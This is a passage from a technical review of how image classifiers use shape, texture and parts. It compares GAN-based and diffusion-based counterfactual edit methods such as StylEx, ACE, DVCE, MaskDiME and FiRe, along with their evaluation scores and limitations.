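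The two paintings in each pair contain the same pieces, so a network that only counts local patterns should give the same answer to both. Doshi and colleagues scored a pair as correct only when the network recognised both animals. With nine possible animals, random guessing would get both right about 1 percent of the time.

Across 86 networks, scores ranged from near chance to almost human level. ResNet-50 recognised both animals in 16.7 percent of the 72 pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels did so in 23.6 percent, and one with the same architecture trained to match images with text in 77.8 percent. The two transformers had similar ImageNet accuracy (76 and 75 percent), so ordinary accuracy is a poor indicator of whether a network can use the arrangement of parts.

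A network could succeed by looking at the joins between pieces, which differ between the two paintings. BagNets test this because they can see the joins but not the overall arrangement, and they scored between 1.4 and 5.5 percent. Doshi and colleagues also blocked communication between distant parts of the image in a high-scoring transformer. Its score collapsed when they did this in the middle layers, but hardly changed when they blocked communication between neighbouring parts. This shows that the network depends on long-range relations to solve the task.

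Robust training and training on repainted photographs both greatly increased shape bias but hardly changed the anagram score. *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (2023) had similarly concluded that networks can resist style transfer and still respond mainly to local features. Networks evidently learn to ignore texture more easily than they learn to recognise whole shapes.

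All of the anagrams are animals painted in black on grey, so a network may fail on them because it handles that style badly. The scoring also makes low scores look worse, because a network must get both paintings in a pair right. A network that recognised 41 percent of the individual paintings, with independent errors, would get both right in only 17 percent of pairs.

### What remains of the texture-bias claim

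Standard CNNs usually follow texture in the original cue-conflict images, even with all 1,000 labels available. But ResNet-50's preference for texture almost disappears when the background is white, so the original score partly reflects how much of the picture the texture covered.

The best-supported part of the claim is that ResNet-50 makes little use of global shape. It kept 83 percent of its accuracy when photographs were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, and it usually failed on the anagrams. But "texture" is too narrow a name for what it uses instead. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. Such texture should mostly survive when photographs are cut into 37-pixel pieces and shuffled, yet the network lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. Allowing for the seams between pieces, the network probably depends on a mixture of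 surface patterns and parts such as eyes or wheels. Later training methods changed this balance without changing the architecture, so it is not inherent to CNNs.

More recent work distinguishes more carefully between preference and reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained networks to favour edges and found that they moved towards shape on cue-conflict images. These networks also lost accuracy more sharply than an ordinary network as shuffling became finer, as we would expect if they relied more on shape. Even so, the paper claims only a shift in preference, not a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

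Like style transfer, any edit to a whole picture tends to change several features at once. Shuffling moves parts, breaks outlines and adds seams. If $f$ is the classifier's score for a class, the experimenter observes a single difference:

$$f(x') - f(x) = e_{\text{parts}} + e_{\text{outline}} + e_{\text{seams}} + \text{interactions},$$

where each $e$ is the effect of one change made alone. Many combinations of values on the right give the same total, and a large effect of one change can cancel another.

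A second edit can help if it differs from the first in only one respect. The strips copied onto unshuffled pictures were meant to measure $e_{\text{seams}}$ alone, and the anagrams rearrange the same pieces. But the strips also cut contours and the anagrams also change the joins, so each test needed a further argument or control. A texture filter can show how much accuracy a network loses without texture, but researchers can only design such an edit for a cue they have already thought of.

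## Edits limited by perceptual distance or drawn by a GAN

An adversarial search, unlike a texture filter, can find cues nobody thought of, but people usually can't interpret the result. In the early 2020s several groups tried to make the results of such searches readable. One group penalised changes inside the network, and others used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to draw the edit. The most thorough of these methods, StylEx, produced lists of ten visual attributes that together flipped the answer on most pictures for five of the six classifiers in its main test. Later methods use diffusion models instead of GANs but raise many of the same questions about what a flipped answer proves.

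### Penalising changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues added one term to the ordinary adversarial search. For a picture $x$ of class $i$ with margin $M_i$, they looked for the edited picture $x'$ that minimises

$$(M_i(x') - T)^2 + \lambda'\sum_{l \in L}\|C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|x' - x\|_2^2.$$

The first term pulls the margin towards a negative target $T$, which flips the answer, and the last keeps the pixel changes small. The middle term, which is new, compares the activations $C^{(l)}$ that the two pictures produce in a set of intermediate layers $L$. In most tests it had 10,000 times the weight of the pixel term.

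An invented example shows how the penalty can move an edit from the background to the object. Suppose that changing the background by one unit alters the intermediate activations by 50 and lowers the margin by 5, while changing the bird by one unit alters them by 2 and lowers the margin by 1. To lower the margin by 5, an ordinary search would change the background by one unit, because the bird would need five. But the background edit alters the activations by 50 and the bird edit by only 10, so the penalty favors the bird edit.

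The penalty discourages edits that exploit amplification from layer to layer. Elliott and colleagues think this amplification partly explains ordinary perturbations and leads away from realistic images. But the formula doesn't refer to objects, so they had to test whether the remaining edits fall on objects.

Elliott and colleagues turned each edit into a blurred map of where the pixels had changed and drew a box around the largest highlighted area. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the penalty reduced the error rate from 46 to 43 percent. Multiplying the map by the classifier's gradient reduced it to 41 percent, compared with 44 percent for the best of ten existing heat-map methods. That lead is small, and they had used the first 1,000 of the same photographs to choose which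 layers to penalise. In a second test, which required only a single point on the object, the penalty raised the success rate from 81.2 to 85.1 percent, but the best existing method reached 88.0 percent.

A map that locates objects well does not necessarily show what the classifier relies on. In one photograph of a lawnmower, the map also covered the legs of the person behind it. This counts as a localisation error, but the classifier may well have used the legs. A deletion test measures reliance more directly. Elliott and colleagues greyed out the most strongly highlighted pixels first and tracked how quickly the classifier's response fell. The average response during deletion was 0.07 with the penalty and 0.10 without it, so the penalised edits had picked out pixels that mattered more to the classifier.

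People still could not see the edits themselves. The map can show that the classifier responds to the bird, but not whether a longer beak or different plumage would have changed the classification. Seeing that requires a generative model, and Elliott and colleagues thought a believable generator for ImageNet photographs was not yet feasible.

### Training a GAN around the classifier

Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues avoided that difficulty in *Explaining in Style* (2021) by working with narrower kinds of picture, such as faces, leaves and retinas. A GAN has a generator that creates pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated pictures realistic. Lang and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a GAN whose generator controls each picture through a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier work had found that a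 single coordinate often controls one visual property.

Ordinary GAN training does not involve the classifier, so the coordinates need not include the properties it uses. StylEx therefore trains a new GAN for each classifier $C$, whose weights stay fixed. An encoder $E$ compresses a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers. The generator receives that list and the classifier's output, and redraws the photograph as $x' = G(E(x), C(x))$. Training minimises

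$$L_{\text{adv}} + L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{cls}}.$$

- $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual GAN loss, which rewards drawings that the discriminator takes for real photographs.
- $L_{\text{reg}}$ encourages equal steps in the generator's internal code to change the picture by similar amounts.
- $L_{\text{rec}} = \|x'-x\|_1 + \text{LPIPS}(x,x') + \|E(x')-E(x)\|_1$ keeps the drawing close to the photograph in its pixels, in the activations it produces in another network, and in the encoder's output.
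- $L_{\text{cls}} = D_{KL}[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)]$ is zero when the classifier gives both pictures the same probabilities. If it gives the photograph a 90 percent probability of being a cat, a drawing that gets 85 percent adds about 0.01 to the loss, and one that gets 50 percent adds about 0.51.

The last term matters most when the classes differ in small details. One of the classifiers detected diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. When Lang and colleagues trained a GAN on the retinal photographs without input from the classifier, it produced only retinas that the classifier classified as healthy.

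### Searching the style coordinates

A second procedure, AttFind, searches for the coordinates that change the classifier's score. To find those for "dog", it starts with a set of pictures that the classifier labels "cat".

1. Change each style coordinate in each picture, once upwards and once downwards, and record how much the "dog" score rises.
2. Average the changes over all the pictures. Discard any coordinate that raises the score in both directions.
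3. Add the coordinate and direction with the largest average to the list.
4. Remove the pictures in which this change raised the score by more than a set threshold.
5. Repeat with the remaining pictures until the list is long enough or no pictures are left.

AttFind keeps near-duplicate coordinates off its list by removing the pictures that each chosen coordinate explains. In an example with 100 cat pictures and three coordinates, the first coordinate raises the "dog" score by 4 in 60 of the pictures, the second raises it by 3 in the same 60, and the third raises it by 2 in the other 40. Their average effects are 2.4, 1.8 and 0.8, so ranking by average would put the third coordinate last. AttFind picks the first coordinate and removes the 60 pictures it explains. The second coordinate has no effect on the remaining 40, so AttFind picks the third next.

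Averaging over many images also protects against quirks in the classifier's score near any one image. Bender and colleagues consider sensitivity to such quirks a weakness of most counterfactual methods. A coordinate is listed only if changing it in the same way shifts the score across many images. If that change alters a single feature, its average effect is close to a direct measurement of how much the classifier relies on that feature.

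For the cat-and-dog classifier, the top attributes included an open or closed mouth, the shape of the eyes, and pointed or dropped ears. A user sees these as pairs of pictures with the classifier's probability in the corner. For example, the ears are upright in one picture and hang down in the other, while the rest of the animal looks much the same. AttFind ranks the attributes but doesn't name them, so the user has to decide what changed.

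The attributes that most affect a classifier's answer for one picture can differ from those with the largest average effect. For one face that a classifier had judged old, Lang and colleagues found five attributes with a considerable effect, which were not the five with the largest average effect. For a leaf classified as sick, changing any one of three attributes had a small effect, but changing all three switched the classifier's answer to "healthy".

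Lang and colleagues tested how much of the classifier's behaviour the lists cover by changing up to ten top attributes together in 1,000 random pictures and counting how many of the classifier's answers flipped. They compared StylEx with AttFind applied to an ordinary GAN. They also tested an older rule that picks the coordinates of an ordinary GAN whose values differ most between the two classes.

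| Classifier | StylEx | AttFind, ordinary GAN | Older rule, ordinary GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

The last two columns show the difference between correlation and reliance. Both methods use the same kind of GAN, but the older rule selects properties that correlate with the class, while AttFind selects properties that change the classifier's output. For faces, the selection rule accounted for almost all of the difference in results, and involving the classifier in the GAN's training added very little.

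Changing ten attributes flipped only a quarter of the answers about cats and dogs, while changing 40 flipped 94 percent. Lang and colleagues say so many were needed because the two animals have many visible differences. A list of 40 attributes is much harder for a person to understand than a list of ten.

### What people could name

Lang and colleagues tested whether two groups of people could understand the attributes. The first group saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. Across four classifiers, they chose correctly 92 to 98 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The second group described each attribute in one to four words. All used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top attribute, and for every attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common.

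This is better evidence of readability than exists for most adversarial perturbations, but it has a gap. The instructions asked for the single most prominent change. If a coordinate alters several properties at once, its effect on the score is roughly

$$\Delta f \approx \sum_k r_k\, m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is how much the coordinate changes property $k$ and $r_k$ is how strongly the classifier responds to that property. Suppose a coordinate adds glasses ($m = 1$) and slightly deepens the wrinkles around the eyes ($m = 0.2$). If the classifier ignores glasses ($r = 0$) but responds to wrinkles ($r = 5$), the score still moves by 1, and everyone who sees the animation will say "glasses". Agreement between users can't rule this out.

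The studies also left out the retinal classifier, which had the highest flip rate. Lang and colleagues report that its top attributes matched known signs of the disease, but a lay participant could hardly have judged that. For a later paper, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024), a panel of clinicians, social scientists and other experts interpreted StylEx attributes for eight medical tasks. Some attributes were familiar signs, such as the spoke-shaped opacities of a cataract, but others were not medical. For example, thicker eyeliner lowered the predicted haemoglobin level, probably because women wear more make-up and tend to have lower haemoglobin than men.

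A chest X-ray classifier that predicted patients' race seemed to respond to the position of the collarbones. The apparent position of the collarbones also depends on whether the patient is standing or lying in a hospital bed, and the proportions of these two kinds of X-ray differed between racial groups in the dataset. "Collarbone position" therefore describes the visible change accurately, but may not explain well why the change predicts race. Lang and Cole-Lewis present the attributes as hypotheses to investigate and say that the method does not establish causes.

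### Pasting in a real object

Even if people name the visible change correctly, it may not be what changes the classifier's score. The classifier loss in StylEx trains the generator to reproduce the classifier's output by any means, including a pattern too faint to see. If such a pattern accompanied the drooping ears, it could change the score as an adversarial attack does, while the ears appeared to be the cause. For retinas, the match with known signs of disease makes this less likely, but the flip rate alone can't rule it out. One way to test this is to reproduce the visible change without the generator.

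Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, built their method around a check of this kind. They used BigGAN, which draws pictures of the ImageNet classes, to make a square patch covering a sixteenth of a photograph. The search changes the generator's internal activations by $\delta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\, y_{\text{targ}})\big] + L_{\text{reg}}.$$

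Here $A$ inserts the patch into photograph $x$ at position $l$ after a random distortion $t$, such as a blur or rotation, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ discourages fine-grained patterns. Because the loss is an average, one patch has to work in many photographs and positions. When Casper and colleagues printed ten of their best patches and photographed them beside nine everyday objects, the classifier still gave the target class an average probability of 31 percent.

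In the best-known example, Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make ResNet-50 label bees as flies. A patch optimised pixel by pixel contained no recognisable objects, but the patches from the GAN showed coloured circles. They guessed that adding colourful balls to a picture of a bee would make the network label it a fly. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into such a picture, the network's output changed from "bee" with 55 percent probability to "fly" with 97 percent.

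The traffic light came from a real photograph, so a pattern hidden in the GAN's output can't explain this result. But the test doesn't show how common the dependence is. Casper and colleagues, who call their evaluation a proof of concept, tried up to ten objects for such an attack and display the six photographs out of 50 in which the chosen object had the largest effect. Pasting unrelated objects of the same size into all 50 would give a fairer comparison. A traffic light also has a dark casing and straight edges, so the circles may not have caused the result.

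The network also seems to treat coloured circles as evidence for a fly mainly when the picture already contains a bee, a dependence that a list of features for each class would miss. When Casper and colleagues generated pictures from scratch to maximise the network's "fly" score, they found little that resembled a traffic light. Similarly, pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could change the network's answer to "African elephant", but pictures generated to maximise "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

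### Attributes chosen in words

StylEx and the feature-level patches both leave the naming until after the search. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, reversed the order. The user first types a list of attributes, and CLIP, the network trained to match images with captions, translates each one into an edit. For eyeglasses, the method computes

$$\Delta t = \text{CLIP}(\text{"a face with eyeglasses"}) - \text{CLIP}(\text{"a face"})$$

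and converts the difference into a direction $\Delta s$ in the style coordinates of an existing StyleGAN. An edited picture is then

$$\hat{x} = G\Big(s + \sum_i w_i \frac{\Delta s_i}{\|\Delta s_i\|}\Big),$$

where $s$ holds the original coordinates and $w_i$ is the strength of attribute $i$. The search adjusts only these strengths until the classifier's answer changes. Penalties keep the overall structure of the picture intact and hold constant, in CLIP's judgement, the property that the classifier is supposed to detect.

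That second penalty separates the method from StylEx. Drooping ears make a cat look more like a dog, so a classifier that responds to them may be working properly. Luo and colleagues instead look for changes that should not affect the classifier's answer. When they tested a classifier for eyeglasses, the search could not just add or remove a pair, and bushy eyebrows had the strongest influence.

Luo and colleagues compare attributes by changing one at a time and averaging the resulting shift in the classifier's probability. To test this, they trained an age classifier on faces chosen so that a fringe almost always went with youth, and the fringe had the largest effect. They then repeated the measurement with AttGAN, a generator trained on labelled faces to control 15 attributes separately. The fringe again had the largest effect, but the classifier appeared less sensitive to the other attributes.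 Luo and colleagues suggest that AttGAN separates the attributes better. If so, some of the sensitivity that their own method assigned to other attributes probably came from edits that also altered the fringe.

They had tested for such mixing by using CLIP to identify which attributes changed in 1,000 edited pictures, and it mostly identified the intended one. But CLIP had also supplied the directions of the edits, so if it confuses two attributes, that can affect both the edit and the check.

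Luo and colleagues can apply the same GAN to new classifiers without retraining it, which StylEx does not allow, but their results depend on which attributes the user thinks to type in. With five attributes, the search flipped 62 percent of the age classifier's answers. Adding beard, smiling and lipstick raised this to 91 percent. A user who stopped at the first five would not have learned that smiling mattered.

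They also trained the age classifier further on a mixture of ordinary and edited faces, using its original answers as labels for the edited ones. It then withstood 96 percent of the edits from a long search, up from 9 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed at 86 percent. The classifier could evidently judge age without much of what the edits changed, unless it had only learned to recognise pictures that the GAN had altered.

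### Features the generator cannot draw

A GAN trained on faces draws only faces, so explaining a classifier for another kind of picture usually requires another GAN. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that StyleGAN works poorly outside its training domain. BigGAN covers many classes, but Casper and colleagues still say that the quality of the generator limits their method.

The retinal classifier shows how a gap in the generator can mislead. The classifier was at least 95 percent accurate, so it must have used something in the photographs. Yet with the ordinary GAN, no combination of the top ten attributes flipped any of its answers. That GAN had never learned to draw the signs of disease, so a researcher with no other GAN might have wrongly concluded that the classifier ignored every visible property. Non-robust features may go missing in the same way, since training for realism does little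 to make a generator reproduce them.

StylEx left a third of the answers about wild cats unchanged, and the reason is unclear. The classifier might depend on many weaker attributes further down the list, as it did for cats and dogs, or on patterns the GAN could not draw. Even the 100 percent flip rate for retinas does not show that the list is complete, because an edit can flip an answer by changing only some of the features a classifier uses.

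## Edits made with diffusion models

The GAN methods worked best on narrow categories of images, such as faces or retinal scans. Diffusion models can generate a much wider range and have become the usual choice for making counterfactual edits. The newest methods can change a classifier's prediction on almost any face with a small, realistic edit. But they keep the edit realistic by blocking other changes, some of which may involve features the classifier relies on.

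### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Researchers train a diffusion model by adding noise to images and teaching a network to estimate the noise. They mix an image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, for example, the mixture contains 0.8 times the image and 0.6 times the noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$.

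To generate a picture, the model works backwards from the last step:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Predict the noise in the current image $x_t$.
3. Subtract a small part of the predicted noise. This gives the mean $\mu_\theta(x_t, t)$ of the next image.
4. Add a little fresh noise, whose variance $\Sigma_\theta(x_t, t)$ the network also predicts, to get $x_{t-1}$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

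To edit a photograph, the method first adds a moderate amount of noise to it. The overall layout remains visible, and the model redraws the details. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022), give the standard rule for steering this process towards a target class $y$. It shifts the mean at every step:

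$$\mu_t = \mu_\theta(x_t,t) + \Sigma_\theta(x_t,t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t),$$

where $p(y \mid x_t)$ is the classifier's probability for the target. The gradient gives the pixel changes that raise this probability fastest, just as in an adversarial attack. The difference is that more denoising follows each push from the classifier, and this tends to erase changes that don't resemble parts of real images.

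Ordinary classifiers have trained only on clean images, so their gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. A cheap remedy is to solve the mixing formula for the clean image, using the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The classifier then receives $\hat{x}_0$ instead of $x_t$. This takes only one prediction, but the estimate is rough when the image is very noisy.

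### DiME: gradients from fully denoised images

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie avoided the rough estimate in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022). Their method, DiME, denoises the image completely before each push from the classifier. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, give the loss that it computes on the clean result $\hat{x}$:

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}}(\hat{x}, y) + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda_l \|\hat{x}-x\|_1.$$

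The first term falls as the target becomes more probable. The second penalises differences in structure and appearance from the original $x$, and the third penalises differences in pixel values. DiME divides the gradient of this loss by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and uses it to shift the noisy image. If the classifier's prediction doesn't change to the target, DiME starts again with more weight on the first term.

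Later denoising removes most of the fine patterns that the classifier's gradient adds at each step. Patterns added in the last few steps are more likely to remain because little denoising follows them. The method doesn't confine the edit to one part of the image, and Guo and colleagues note that DiME often changes the background as well.

Complete denoising is also slow. With DiME's usual settings, editing starts 60 steps from the end, so a full run of denoising at each step would take $60 + 59 + \dots + 1 = 1{,}830$ steps. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) report around 1,800 steps per picture in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. But when Guo and colleagues replaced complete denoising with the one-step estimate and changed nothing else, the share of successful edits fell from 97.2 to 55.2 percent, and the images became much less realistic.

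### DVCE: a gradient borrowed from a robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues kept the one-step estimate in their method, DVCE. When they steered the diffusion model with a standard classifier, the picture hardly changed, and the result resembled an adversarial perturbation. Denoising alone had not made the classifier's gradient interpretable, so they added a second, robust classifier, whose gradients tend to follow the visible parts of objects.

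Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier under test and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30 degrees, DVCE uses $w$. Otherwise it moves $w$ to the edge of a cone around $v$, in the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. Any direction less than 90 degrees from $v$ raises the tested classifier's score, at least for a small step. At 30 degrees the score rises at 87 percent of the fastest possible rate.

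DVCE then takes this direction and the gradient of the distance from the original image, scales each to length 1, and combines them with fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.15. Because the scaling removes differences in gradient size, Augustin and colleagues could use the same weights for every picture and every classifier. The distance is the sum of absolute pixel changes, which favours edits that leave most of the picture unchanged. In one example, mashed potato turned into guacamole while the bowl stayed the same.

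The formula removes none of the noise in the tested classifier's gradient, although that is the cone's purpose. Three quarters of the squared length of $u$ still comes from $v$, and the other quarter comes from the robust classifier. Denoising presumably removes the noise-like part. If so, most of what a person sees in the finished edit comes from the robust classifier's quarter.

Twenty people judged edits from DVCE and two other methods. They found the changes meaningful in 62.0 percent of DVCE's pictures, compared with 48.4 percent for the sparse edits of Boreiko and colleagues and 38.7 percent for an adapted image-editing method. They called only 34.7 percent of DVCE's pictures realistic, compared with 52.2 percent for the image-editing method, but they judged realism regardless of whether the picture showed the target class. All three methods explained a robust classifier, so the study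 did not test DVCE's cone projection, the step that makes it work on standard classifiers.

### ACE: an attack through a denoising filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), did without a robust classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary adversarial attack but puts a filter in front of the classifier. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a small amount of noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, usually in five denoising steps. The attack searches for the image $x'$ that minimises

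$$L_{\text{class}}(F_\tau(x'), y) + \lambda_d\, d(x', x),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the original. It uses projected gradient descent without a limit on the size of the change. A pattern that the filter erases cannot lower the loss, so the attack has to find changes that survive denoising. The classifier's weights stay as they were.

The filter can also alter things that don't matter to the classifier, such as the hairstyle in an edit meant to add a smile. ACE removes these changes in a second stage. It marks the regions where the attacked image differs most from the original, enlarges them slightly, and denoises the image again. At each denoising step, it replaces the area outside the marked regions with the same area of the original, noised to the same level. The final image matches the original outside those regions, and the model blends the two parts.

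ACE's filter does not completely exclude changes that exploit quirks. To save time, Jeanneret and colleagues used a shortened series of denoising steps during the attack. When they denoised the attacked faces with the same short series, nearly 100 percent of the answers for "smile" flipped, but with the full series only 93.4 percent did. They had expected a drop because they built the attack around the short series, but some flips evidently depended on details that one realistic redrawing of the face kept and another lost.

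Jeanneret and colleagues also used photographs of real people to test what the edits suggested. Many edits that changed a face from "young" to "old" added a frown, so they photographed someone with and without a frown, and the classifier's prediction changed. Edits towards "smiling" suggested that high cheekbones and red cheeks mattered. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up on the cheeks raised its confidence. Like the pasted traffic light, these photographs rule out a pattern hidden in a generator's output as the cause, but they are single demonstrations and don't show how often a frown or high cheekbones change the prediction.

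### What the standard scores measure

Most later papers compare methods with the same set of scores:

- The **flip rate** is the share of edited pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class.
- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) measures realism. It compares the activations that a separate network produces for a set of edited pictures and a set of real ones, and lower is better.
- **Split FID** compares edited versions of one half of the pictures with the untouched other half. Jeanneret and colleagues introduced it because an edit that leaves most pixels alone gets a good ordinary FID almost automatically.
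- **Face similarity** compares a face-recognition network's encodings of the original and edited faces, with 1 for identical encodings. For other subjects, a similar score called S³ uses a general image network.
- **Attributes changed** counts how many facial attributes, such as glasses or a beard, differ before and after the edit according to another network.
- The **transition score** (usually called COUT) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the classifier's probabilities move from the old class to the new one between the original and the edited picture.

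None of these scores tests whether the visible change flipped the answer. The flip rate and the transition score use the tested classifier but measure the effect of the whole edit, and the other scores use different networks. As with StylEx, a pattern too faint to see could flip the answer while the visible change appears to be the cause, and the edit could still score very well on all of them. An ordinary adversarial perturbation, with no visible change, would probably do well on most of them too.

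Guo and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanations generally lack ground truth, which makes them hard to check causally. The scores are useful for comparing how tidy and reliable the edits are.

### Faster and more local edits

MaskDiME, the method of Guo and colleagues, speeds up DiME by going back to the one-step estimate. To compensate, it makes the loss's guidance several times stronger and, at every step, lets the image change only at the pixels where the classifier's gradient is largest. These are the top 5 percent of pixels for smiles and the top 10 percent for most other tasks. A second, smaller selection limits which changes carry over into the clean image that the classifier receives next.

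On faces from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, the stronger push without selection flipped every answer but gave an FID of 15.94. A fixed selection reduced the FID to 4.21, and one that adapted at each step reduced it to 0.71.

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the noise at a fixed level instead of reducing it step by step. It mixes 60 percent of the photograph with 40 percent noise. A different type of generative network then predicts the clean image in one step, and the classifier's gradient adjusts the noisy version. This cycle repeats up to 15 times, stopping once the target's probability reaches 85 percent.

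The next table gives the results Zeng and colleagues report for changing "smile" on CelebA. The ACE results are for the version that penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Transition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 3.72 | 0.53 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 2.94 | 0.78 |
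| MaskDiME | 100.0% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 2.78 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100.0% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 1.71 | 0.57 |

FiRe has the lowest transition score of the three newer methods because it stops early, before the classifier's confidence rises further. On a higher-resolution set of faces, removing early stopping raised the score from 0.62 to 0.66 and worsened FID from 1.98 to 3.47.

The methods also work outside portraits. MaskDiME flipped every answer on two sets of street scenes, where the classifier decides whether a car should go forward or slow down. On three pairs of similar ImageNet classes, such as cougar and cheetah, it flipped at least 99.7 percent of answers, compared with a reported zero for DiME. MaskDiME's FID on these pairs was between 32 and 38, far worse than for faces, and Guo and colleagues warn that noisy gradients may make it select the wrong region. On chest X-rays, FiRe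 removed pacemakers and flipped every answer, with an FID of 17.4 against 22.0 for MaskDiME.

FiRe made 1,000 smile edits in 6.37 minutes, or about 0.4 seconds each. Zeng and colleagues found it roughly three times faster than MaskDiME, which Guo and colleagues had found to be over 30 times faster than DiME. However, FiRe needs a new generative network for each dataset, whereas MaskDiME uses existing diffusion models. Training the CelebA network took about 20 hours on four large graphics processors.

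The methods impose much of the focus seen in these edits. If a classifier judged age from the overall colour of the photograph, MaskDiME would still have to confine its edit to a tenth of the pixels. FiRe is stricter, keeping only the largest connected patch of high-gradient pixels at each cycle and copying the original photograph back everywhere else. The visible edit therefore always lies in one patch, even if the classifier depends on both the mouth and the creases around the eyes. Zeng and colleagues also set the initial share of pixels separately for each task, at 5 percent for a smile, 12 for age and 20 for a pacemaker. A small edit around the mouth is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier uses only that area.

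### Images that two classifiers disagree about

In *DiG-IN* (2024), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein used two classifiers to steer a diffusion model towards images on which the classifiers disagree as much as possible. The results supported earlier findings that robust classifiers favour shape, and revealed systematic errors in classifiers built from CLIP. The researchers also generated images that strongly activate single neurons, to look for unwanted features.

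Both classifiers receive the same image, so any difference between their answers must come from the classifiers, not the generator. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find a weakness that only one of them has, but it cannot reveal a shortcut they share, because both would give the same answer. A person may also misread which part of the image causes the disagreement, as with the images that Reznik and colleagues made so that robust classifiers would disagree.

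### What a realism constraint can hide

Ilyas and colleagues argued that a method that forces explanations to look sensible will hide part of what a classifier uses. This objection is more pressing for diffusion edits because they are so effective at making explanations look sensible. Suppose a classifier's margin for "smiling" is $2a + 3b$, where $a$ measures the curve of the mouth and $b$ is a faint pattern in the skin that usually accompanies a smile. A neutral face with $a = b = -1$ has a margin of −5. A diffusion model that erases faint patterns can change only $a$, so it has to raise $a$ above 1.5 to flip the classification. The edited picture shows a broad smile, and viewers can't tell from it that the classifier gives more weight to the skin pattern.

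An example from Augustin and colleagues comes close to showing this in a real network. They used a standard transformer to steer a picture of a ladybird towards "weevil", another kind of beetle. The transformer gave "weevil" a probability of 99 percent both with and without the cone, but the picture hardly changed without the cone and showed a convincing weevil with it.

So the visible weevil wasn't necessary to flip the transformer's label. It may still have been sufficient, since the transformer had learned from real weevils and presumably responds to their shape. The edit can't show whether it was, because the cone keeps the search moving mostly along the transformer's own gradient, and some of the faint changes that worked before may remain beneath the visible ones. Someone could test the visible part alone by having an artist redraw it, or by steering the diffusion model with only the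 robust classifier, and then running the transformer on the result.

Borrowing a gradient also makes comparisons between classifiers harder to interpret. Augustin and colleagues made edits for three standard networks. For all three, the edits that turned a mosque into a church or a stupa (a domed Buddhist monument) mainly changed the roof and towers. They suggest that these are the most prominent features for all three networks. But they used the same robust classifier each time, so the similarity could have come from that classifier's reliance on roofs and towers.

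### A classifier built into the generator

Oueslati and colleagues put a classifier inside the diffusion model, so steering the edit requires no gradients from outside it. In their method, C-VCE, the denoising network predicts a list of concepts, such as "smiling" and "young", partway through its computation. The user changes an entry in this list, and the later part of the network generates an image to match. A penalty and a gradient-based selection of pixels keep the rest of the image close to the original.

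When adding smiles to CelebA faces, C-VCE flipped a separate classifier's prediction 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for a version of DVCE that edits a compressed form of the image. C-VCE changed pixels 31 percent less on average and avoided the glowing teeth that the DVCE version often produced.

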